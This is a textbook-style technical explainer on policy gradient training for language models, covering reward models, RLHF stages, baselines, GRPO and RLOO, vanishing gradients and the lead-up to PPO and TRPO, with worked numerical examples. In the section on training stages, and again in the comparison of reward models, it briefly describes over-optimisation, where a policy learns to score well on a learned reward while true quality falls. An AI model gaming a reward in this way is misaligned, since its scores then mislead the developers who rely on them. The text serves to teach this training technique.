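# Policy gradient methods, learned rewards and preference-based fine-tuning: PPO, RLHF and DPO

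## Policies, rewards and human comparisons

Policy gradient methods train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that earn reward, and early work on them focused on games and control problems. Their best-known use today is in language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the policy gradient method most closely associated with RLHF, and it limits how much each update changes the model. DPO (direct preference optimization) is an alternative that fits the model to the same human choices without reinforcement learning.

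### States, actions and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces state, action, policy and reward with CartPole, a control task that works as a simple game. The player pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The *state* is the situation at one moment, given by the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. An *action* is one push. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In one state, it might give 0.7 to a push left and 0.3 to a push right. The *reward* is one point for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on the track. The game ends as soon as either condition fails.

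A *trajectory* is the full record of one play, from the first state to the last. Its probability is the probability of the first state, multiplied at every step by two further factors:

π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Training can change only the first factor, because the second is the physics of the cart, which is part of the environment. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A play that earns 40 points has a return of 40 without discounting and about 33 with γ = 0.99.

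The same policy can produce plays of different lengths, so training maximises the average return over trajectories, called the *expected return*. If each step earns a reward of 1, and half of all plays last 40 steps and half last 100, the undiscounted expected return is 70. When an episode consists of one action and one score, return and reward are the same, and the usual term is *expected reward*.

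### A language model as a policy

A language model already has the form of a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" may be a single token, or it may split into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in terms of states and actions. The first state is the prompt, and each later state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so there is no randomness in the transition. The trajectory ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token.

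For a prompt x and an answer y made of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 thus has probability 0.18.

Given this product, one can also treat the entire answer as a single action with probability π(y | x). *CPGD* (2025) calls the two descriptions token-level and response-level. The response-level problem has one prompt, one choice and one score, with no transitions to model. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a one-step problem a *bandit*. This description fits RLHF because the reward is usually given once, for the complete answer. Lambert notes that implementations usually set γ to 1 for the same reason, so that the final score counts equally for early and late tokens.

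For a single answer to a single prompt, the response-level and token-level descriptions agree on the probability and score of each possible answer, and therefore on the expected reward. They differ in how they distribute credit. If a long answer goes wrong in one sentence in the middle, a response-level method applies the same number to every token. A token-level method can estimate the likely final score after each token and credit or penalize that token for the change. This requires a *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward from unfinished text.

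Papers disagree on whether it is useful to model an answer token by token rather than as a single action. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that modelling partial answers is unnecessary because the reward model's score is assigned only at the end-of-sequence token and the transitions are deterministic, which reduces the problem to a bandit. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues that a policy that maps a prompt straight to a distribution over sentences ignores the fact that the model writes one token at a time, and that token-level rewards have advantages over a single reward for the sentence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes the feedback in the bandit version as sparse. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard RLHF with PPO mixes the two approaches, since it learns a reward for whole answers but optimises it token by token.

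The reduction to a bandit is valid for one prompt and one answer. It does not carry over unchanged to a conversation, or to a model that calls outside tools, because the next state then depends partly on what a user or a program sends back. Even in the simple case, the reduction shows only that a critic isn't strictly needed in principle, and experiments are needed to find out whether one helps in practice.

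### Goals that are easier to judge than to define

The CartPole reward fits on one line, but many goals are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning at scale, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. A simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but doesn't do what the designer wanted. Demonstrating the task is another option, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body very different from a human's. People can still recognise the result they want. For example, someone who can't perform a backflip or describe one in an equation can say which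 of two video clips looks more like one.

Much of what people want from text is like this. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. A reader may well prefer one poem, but the request has no single correct answer, whereas a question about who is president does. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that for properties such as tone, politeness or safety, comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Other tasks can be checked without a human judge, for example by running a unit test on a program or comparing the answer to a sum with a known solution. The score from such a check is called a *verifiable reward*.

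Comparisons that are easy to make can still be inaccurate. A preferred answer is only judged better than the alternative, and Lambert observes that both may be wrong. The way an interface displays the options can also influence the choice. The systems that Christiano and colleagues had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would be too expensive to have people score directly. They instead collected a limited number of comparisons, trained a *reward model* to predict them, and used it to score everything else.

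### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison records which of two outputs won, whereas a policy gradient needs a number for each output. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers a to b with a probability equal to a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

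P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The curve also describes how judges err. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's true reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the formula above. Mistakes are then common when two answers are similar in quality and very rare when they differ greatly.

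Real judges do not quite fit this model. People make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given response was random. The model also imposes a single consistent ranking, so if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must usually beat c. Liu and colleagues stress that the standard form also treats all annotators as sharing one set of preferences. If half of them strongly prefer brief answers and the other half strongly prefer detailed ones, the fitted scores for the two kinds of answer come out about equal, as they would if no one had a preference.

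To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison they then minimise

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are level it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer trails by 2 it is 2.13. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability of the human choice. That is 0.12 for a pair the reward model already orders correctly by a margin of 2, and 0.88 for a pair it gets wrong by the same margin.

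Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards. Let r(a) = 3 and r(b) = 1. The predicted probability that a wins is sigmoid(3 − 1) = sigmoid(2) = 0.88. Now add 100 to both scores:

sigmoid(103 − 101) = sigmoid(2) = 0.88

Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so comparison data cannot distinguish the original reward model from the shifted one. The constant can also differ between prompts, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. A raw score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not establish that the first answer is better. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero. The size of the gap between two answers' rewards does affect the Bradley-Terry prediction. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the predicted probability that people will prefer the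 higher-scoring answer from 0.88 to 0.98.

### The stages of training

RLHF for a language model starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further to imitate good answers to prompts. They then have people compare alternative answers to the same prompts and fit the reward model to those comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy's weights. By Lambert's account, the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training.

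The last stage carries a risk. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and a policy that moves far from that range may find answers that score well without being good. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Developers therefore hold the policy close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, between two probability distributions P and Q:

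KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outcomes y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two answers are possible, the policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

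The KL divergence is an average under P, so we can estimate it by sampling answers from the policy instead of summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for a real prompt. For each sample, we take its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, then average the results. The *KL penalty* is a multiple of this average, subtracted from the reward. It is separate from PPO's limit on each update, which compares the policy with its own recent version rather than the frozen reference.

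### Online and offline training

An *online* method trains on outputs sampled from the current policy, so its data change as the policy changes. An *offline* method trains on a fixed set of comparisons. RLHF with PPO is online, and DPO in its original form is offline.

The terms "online" and "offline" can mislead, because RLHF trains on newly generated answers while the human judgements behind the reward model may be months old. Online training scores whatever the policy currently generates, but the score is an extrapolation whenever that text differs from the text people compared. Offline training doesn't use the policy's new text, so it provides no signal about it. Developers can also take an intermediate approach by collecting new comparisons on a recent version of the model and then running an offline method on them. Lambert points out that writers on preference training often call such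 data "on-policy", although in stricter reinforcement learning usage the term covers only data from the policy's exact current version.

### What a general method would have to do

Policy gradient methods work with many kinds of reward because the update requires only sampled outputs and their scores, not the reward's formula or derivative. A neural network trained on human choices can therefore replace a game's points as the reward. Christiano and colleagues also chose these methods because their reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, and policy gradient methods had already worked with changing rewards.

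A method that can be applied everywhere does not necessarily work well everywhere. To count as a general solution, policy gradients would have to succeed with any reward, including a noisy one learned from people who disagree, and in any domain, whether the output is a robot's movement, an image or a paragraph. They would also have to beat the alternatives, because a method that only matches DPO has little to recommend it if it takes more compute to run. This last condition is the hardest to test because two training runs rarely differ in the algorithm alone, and differences in data, compute or tuning can each look like a difference between methods. The learned reward is not a reliable measure for the comparison either, since a method that raises it very efficiently may simply reach over-optimisation sooner.

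Four kinds of evidence bear on these conditions. Experiments outside language, with simulated robots and games, often have a true score that researchers can hide during training and check afterwards. In human studies, raters judge whether they prefer the trained language model's writing. In controlled comparisons, researchers train the same starting model with PPO, DPO and simpler methods and measure the differences. Developers' reports on deployed models show which methods companies chose when a product depended on the result, but these reports seldom isolate the effect of any one method.

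## How a policy gradient turns scores into weight changes

Raising the expected reward requires working out how to change each of the model's weights, which may number in the billions. The symbol θ denotes the full list of weights, and π_θ denotes the policy they produce. The *gradient* of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes as each weight increases. Changing every weight by a small amount proportional to its entry in the gradient raises the quantity faster than any other small step of the same length. The expected reward is awkward to differentiate because the weights affect only how often the policy produces a given answer, not the answer's score.

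### The log-derivative identity

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is

J(θ) = sum over all answers y of π_θ(y | x) × r(x, y)

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = sum over all answers y of ∇π_θ(y | x) × r(x, y)

A real prompt has far too many possible answers to add up. Sampling can't estimate this sum as it stands either, because sampling estimates averages, in which each term carries the probability of its answer. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies the missing factor. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, we can replace ∇π with π × ∇log π:

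∇J(θ) = sum over all answers y of π_θ(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π_θ(y | x)

This is the average of r × ∇log π over answers sampled from the policy. To estimate it, the training program samples some answers, scores them, computes ∇log π for each one and averages the products. Moving the weights in the direction of ∇log π makes that answer more likely, and the score sets the size of the move.

The resulting formula does not contain the derivative of the reward, so the score can come from a learned reward model as easily as from a game. This is especially useful for text because an answer is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it cannot be changed by an infinitesimal amount to measure the slope of the reward.

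The environment drops out in a similar way. Taking the logarithm of a trajectory's probability turns the product of policy and environment factors into a sum:

log p(trajectory) = log P(s₀) + sum of log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + sum of log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first and last terms don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero. One can therefore train a cart's controller without knowing the equations of motion. For a language model, as Lambert points out, the remaining term is a sum of gradients of token log-probabilities, which standard software computes automatically.

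### Three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 4. The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. A language model computes its probabilities from unrestricted numbers called *logits*, by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total (the *softmax* function). For simplicity, let each of the three answers have one logit of its own, and let those logits be the weights. Working out the formula above then gives

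gradient on an answer's logit = its probability × (its reward − expected reward)

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward − 1.9 | Gradient on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.42 |

Adding these gradients to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the expected reward rises to 2.31. B's logit hardly changes because its reward is close to the average. The size of each gradient also depends on the answer's probability. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the gradient on C's logit would be only 0.0026, even though C would still be by far the best answer.

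A real training run estimates this update from samples instead of calculating it exactly. A single sample y with reward r changes the logit of y by r × (1 − its probability) and the logit of every other answer by −r × that answer's probability. Sampling C gives (−2.0, −1.2, 3.2) for the three logits, which is roughly the right direction. Sampling A gives (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), which makes the worst answer more likely because its reward is positive. The average over many samples is still (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42), but any one sample can be far from it.

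### Subtracting a baseline

A *baseline* b is a number that we subtract from every reward before multiplying. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on which answer the policy sampled. The extra term it introduces is b times the average of ∇log π, and that average is zero:

sum of π × ∇log π = sum of ∇π = ∇(sum of π) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the weights can alter their sum.

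With b = 1.9 in the example, a sample of A gives (−0.45, 0.27, 0.18) and now pushes A down. The *variance* of an estimate is its average squared distance from the true value. Summed over the three logits, the variance of a one-sample estimate is 3.88 without a baseline and 0.64 with this one, so about a sixth as many samples give the same precision. The difference can be much larger with a learned reward, because comparison data don't determine the constant in the scores. If the reward model added 100 to every score, the variance would be about 6,500 without a baseline but still 0.64 with the expected reward as the baseline.

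The reward minus the expected reward is the *advantage* of the answer. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. Here, a baseline of 2.33 would lower the variance slightly further, to 0.53.

The same identity lets developers treat the score as a constant when differentiating, even if it includes a KL penalty. Subtracting a multiple of log(π / π_ref) makes the score depend on the weights, but differentiating that term adds only a multiple of the average of ∇log π, which is zero.

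REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy gradient algorithm. Its name is an acronym for the parts of the update: a nonnegative factor (the learning rate), an "offset reinforcement" (the reward minus a baseline) and a "characteristic eligibility" (∇log π). A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far. It takes little compute, but it mixes prompts together. If the scores on one prompt lie around 5 and those on another around −3, a common baseline of 1 makes nearly every answer to the first prompt look good and nearly every answer to the second look bad. A better baseline estimates the expected score for each prompt.

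### Estimating the advantage with a critic

A critic supplies a separate baseline for every state. Let V(s) be its prediction of the reward still to come from state s. After each action, we can compare the prediction made beforehand with the reward received plus the new prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A positive δ means that the action left the policy in a better position than the critic expected. *Generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman and colleagues analysed, combines this surprise with the later ones:

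Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises count. Suppose a three-token answer ends with a score of 0, there is no discounting, and the critic predicts 0.6 from the prompt, 0.7 after the first token and 0.2 after the second.

| Token | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
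| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic. The second token gets most of the blame and the first gets a little credit. If the critic is wrong about unfinished text, the estimate is biased, meaning it stays wrong however many samples we average. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus its prediction at that point. The critic then acts only as a baseline, so its mistakes cause no bias, but every token's estimate includes the randomness of everything that came after it. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than this randomness, because bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

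In their experiments with simulated robots, the best values of λ usually lay between 0.9 and 0.99. The critic may be less useful for training language models. *Back to Basics* trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase in λ. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so the variance is low and reducing it further isn't worth the bias. These results measure only the learned reward, not whether people would prefer the text.

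A critic also takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, notes that the critic is typically another network about as large as the policy. It also notes that a critic accurate at every token is hard to train when the reward model usually scores only the last token.

### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Baselines can take less compute with language models, because a developer can sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group. The answers are sampled independently, so the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored and the proof above applies exactly.

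*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the whole group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from that average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping of probability ratios. The original version used a learned reward model and 64 answers per question.

Suppose the policy in the three-answer example produces A, A, B and C. The rewards for the last three answers are 1, 2 and 4, which average 2.33, so the first A's RLOO advantage is 1 − 2.33 = −1.33. For GRPO, the average of all four rewards is 2 and their standard deviation is the square root of (1 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 4, or 1.22.

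| Sampled answer | Reward | Exact advantage | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.9 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| A | 1 | −0.9 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2.1 | 2.67 | 1.63 |

With four samples, the RLOO advantages give an estimated gradient of (−0.67, 0, 0.67) on the three logits. The exact gradient is (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42), so the estimate points in about the right direction.

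A group average that includes the answer's own reward depends on that answer, which seems to break the condition on baselines. This is harmless because, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, subtracting the group average gives exactly the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1) / G, where G is the group size. In the example, the centred rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 2, and multiplying them by 4/3 gives the RLOO column. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for the smaller advantages.

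Dividing by the standard deviation is a more substantial change, because the factor varies from prompt to prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4, for example, would turn the GRPO advantages into −0.71, −0.71, 0 and 1.41.

### Two biases in GRPO

Liu and colleagues identified two ways in which GRPO departs from the true gradient of expected reward. The first comes from answer length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but −0.001 if it has 1,000. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more per token than long ones.

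Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and omits the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers on test questions substantially shorter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers also grew longer throughout training, and some of that growth, often attributed to better reasoning, may have come from the loss formula. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined also divided by answer length, although PPO's published formula does not.

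The other bias concerns difficulty. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, GRPO puts the greatest emphasis on prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The guide gives the example of a group of eight answers that splits 7 to 1. If only one answer is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. In a group that splits evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each right answer gets an advantage of 1.

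That is true of the largest individual advantages but not of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the complete update for right-or-wrong rewards:

GRPO update = σ × (average ∇log π of right answers − average ∇log π of wrong answers)

Here σ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is σ². For the same difference between right and wrong answers, a 7-to-1 group gets 66% of the weight of an even group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Even groups have the largest effect under both methods, but the division narrows the gap.

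Dividing by the standard deviation σ also changes what training maximises. If p is the policy's chance of solving a prompt, Dr. GRPO increases the average of p. For large groups, GRPO instead increases the average of 2 × arcsin(√p). Both are highest when the policy solves everything, but GRPO's curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The extra weight on hard prompts may be desirable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Step size may explain part of this, because σ² is never more than half of σ and Dr. GRPO therefore takes smaller steps at a given learning rate.

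Dr. GRPO's effect on accuracy can be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in another, about the same as the variation between runs.

With a learned reward, dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. If the rewards in the example were 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 instead of 1, 1, 2 and 4, GRPO would compute the same advantages. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 3 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time, while a lead of 0.03 means 51%. GRPO discards the size of the lead, so a negligible difference in score can produce a full-sized update. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only in the most extreme cases.

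### When the gradient vanishes

If every sampled answer to a prompt has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Exact ties are common when the reward is right or wrong. With success probability p, a group of G answers ties with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

which is 43% for p = 0.9 and G = 8. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which another team had recorded how often a Llama model succeeded. At a group size of 8, it predicts that 44% of the prompts would provide no gradient. At 64 the figure is still 17%. One remedy, which a method called DAPO uses, is to discard tied groups and sample replacements.

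Reward models give finely graded scores, so exact ties are rare. Near-ties cause a related problem that more sampling doesn't solve, because the exact gradient is itself small. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved the following bound for any prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1:

length of ∇J ≤ 6 × L × c × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

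L is the answer length in tokens, and c measures how strongly the network's logits respond to its weights. The standard deviation is over all the answers the policy might give, weighted by their probabilities. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The expected reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as little guidance as one whose answers are all equally good. The bound also applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates, when its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient.

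To see how much this matters, Razin and colleagues ran PPO on seven text-generation datasets with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts for which the pretrained model's answers all got similarly low scores. In two of these, question answering about stories and describing tables, the model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. PPO improved answers to these low-scoring prompts much less than answers to other prompts, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved answers more evenly across prompts.

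Poor exploration could also explain this result, since a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. The researchers therefore built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

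Raising the learning rate didn't help on the story dataset, because it scales up the gradients of all prompts together, so the weak ones remain negligible by comparison. More random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs also failed to raise the training reward. A preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.54. Using only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps led to 96% of the reward that the full supervised stage made possible. This suggests that RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning partly because it makes some good answers likely enough for the policy gradient to find. The experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, so they don't establish how common the problem is in modern RLHF runs.

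### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but the policy gradient depends on it. A reward model that gave A, B and C scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 would rank every pair correctly, yet every gradient in the three-answer example would be a hundred times smaller. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would restore the gradients for that prompt, but no single multiplier would fix a reward model that separates some answers widely and gives nearly equal scores to the ones the policy writes.

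Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a result about training time. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They then prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

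Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum by a factor of 10. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. In the proof, the inaccurate model gives one good answer a very high score, and its mistakes about the other answers have little effect early in training. Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps. The second also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for every possible answer.

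The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia, and RLOO. A high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps in the true reward while preserving every ranking. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the reward variance was as follows:

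| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on some learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. That lead did not last, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could then fall through over-optimisation. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is not a general rule,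 because these figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward.

A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several language models. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed from one language model to another, as a third theorem predicts. High variance makes the policy learn quickly, whether or not the reward model is accurate. Training with the reward model that had the greatest variance for every policy produced the largest increase in that reward model's score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

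This sensitivity to gaps comes from the policy gradient, not from learned rewards in general. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Only the ranking of the answers matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. The same reward model can still be nearly useless for training the policy.

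## How PPO limits the size of each update

A policy gradient is an average over answers sampled from the current policy. After one update, the answers in the batch come from an older version of the policy. Sampling new answers takes time and compute, so developers usually take several gradient steps on each batch anyway, and PPO makes the extra steps safer.

### Why repeated steps on one batch go wrong

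In the earlier example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 4. If the batch contains one A and one B, their RLOO advantages are −1 and 1, and the estimated gradient on the three logits is (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The plain policy gradient formula gives the same estimate at every step on this batch, however far the policy has moved.

| Steps on the batch | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
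|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 2.01 |

The first two steps help. After that, the policy keeps shifting probability from C to B because the batch contains no sample of C to counter the shift. By the tenth step, it produces C less than once in 200 answers, so later batches would rarely show that C is the best answer.

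### The performance difference identity

To decide how far a policy can safely move, we need to predict the new policy's return from data that the old policy produced. The starting point is an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002:

J(new) − J(old) = average, over trajectories of the new policy, of the sum of γᵗ × A_old(sₜ, aₜ)

J is the expected return, and A_old is the advantage of an action relative to the old policy's expected return from that state. The proof uses the fact that, on average, A_old(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ). When we add these terms along a trajectory, the intermediate values of V_old cancel, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's expected return from the starting state.

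The one-step update in the previous section changed the three probabilities to 0.342, 0.332 and 0.326. The advantages under the old policy were −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1, so the identity gives

0.342 × (−0.9) + 0.332 × 0.1 + 0.326 × 2.1 = 0.41

which is the rise in expected reward from 1.90 to 2.31.

The identity is exact, but it requires trajectories from the new policy. Two substitutions make it usable with old data. For the actions, we multiply each advantage by the *probability ratio*, the new probability of the sampled action divided by the old one. An action that the new policy takes twice as often then counts double, and this correction is exact. For the states, we simply keep the ones that the old policy visited, which is an approximation. The result is the *surrogate objective*:

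L(new) = average, over trajectories of the old policy, of the sum of γᵗ × ratioₜ × A_old(sₜ, aₜ)

The three-answer example has only one state, so the surrogate is exact. For a model that writes token by token, changing the first token changes every later state. The surrogate still has the correct gradient at the old policy, but it becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

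### The bound behind TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the error:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + L(new) − C × KL_max, where C = 4 × A_max × γ / (1 − γ)²

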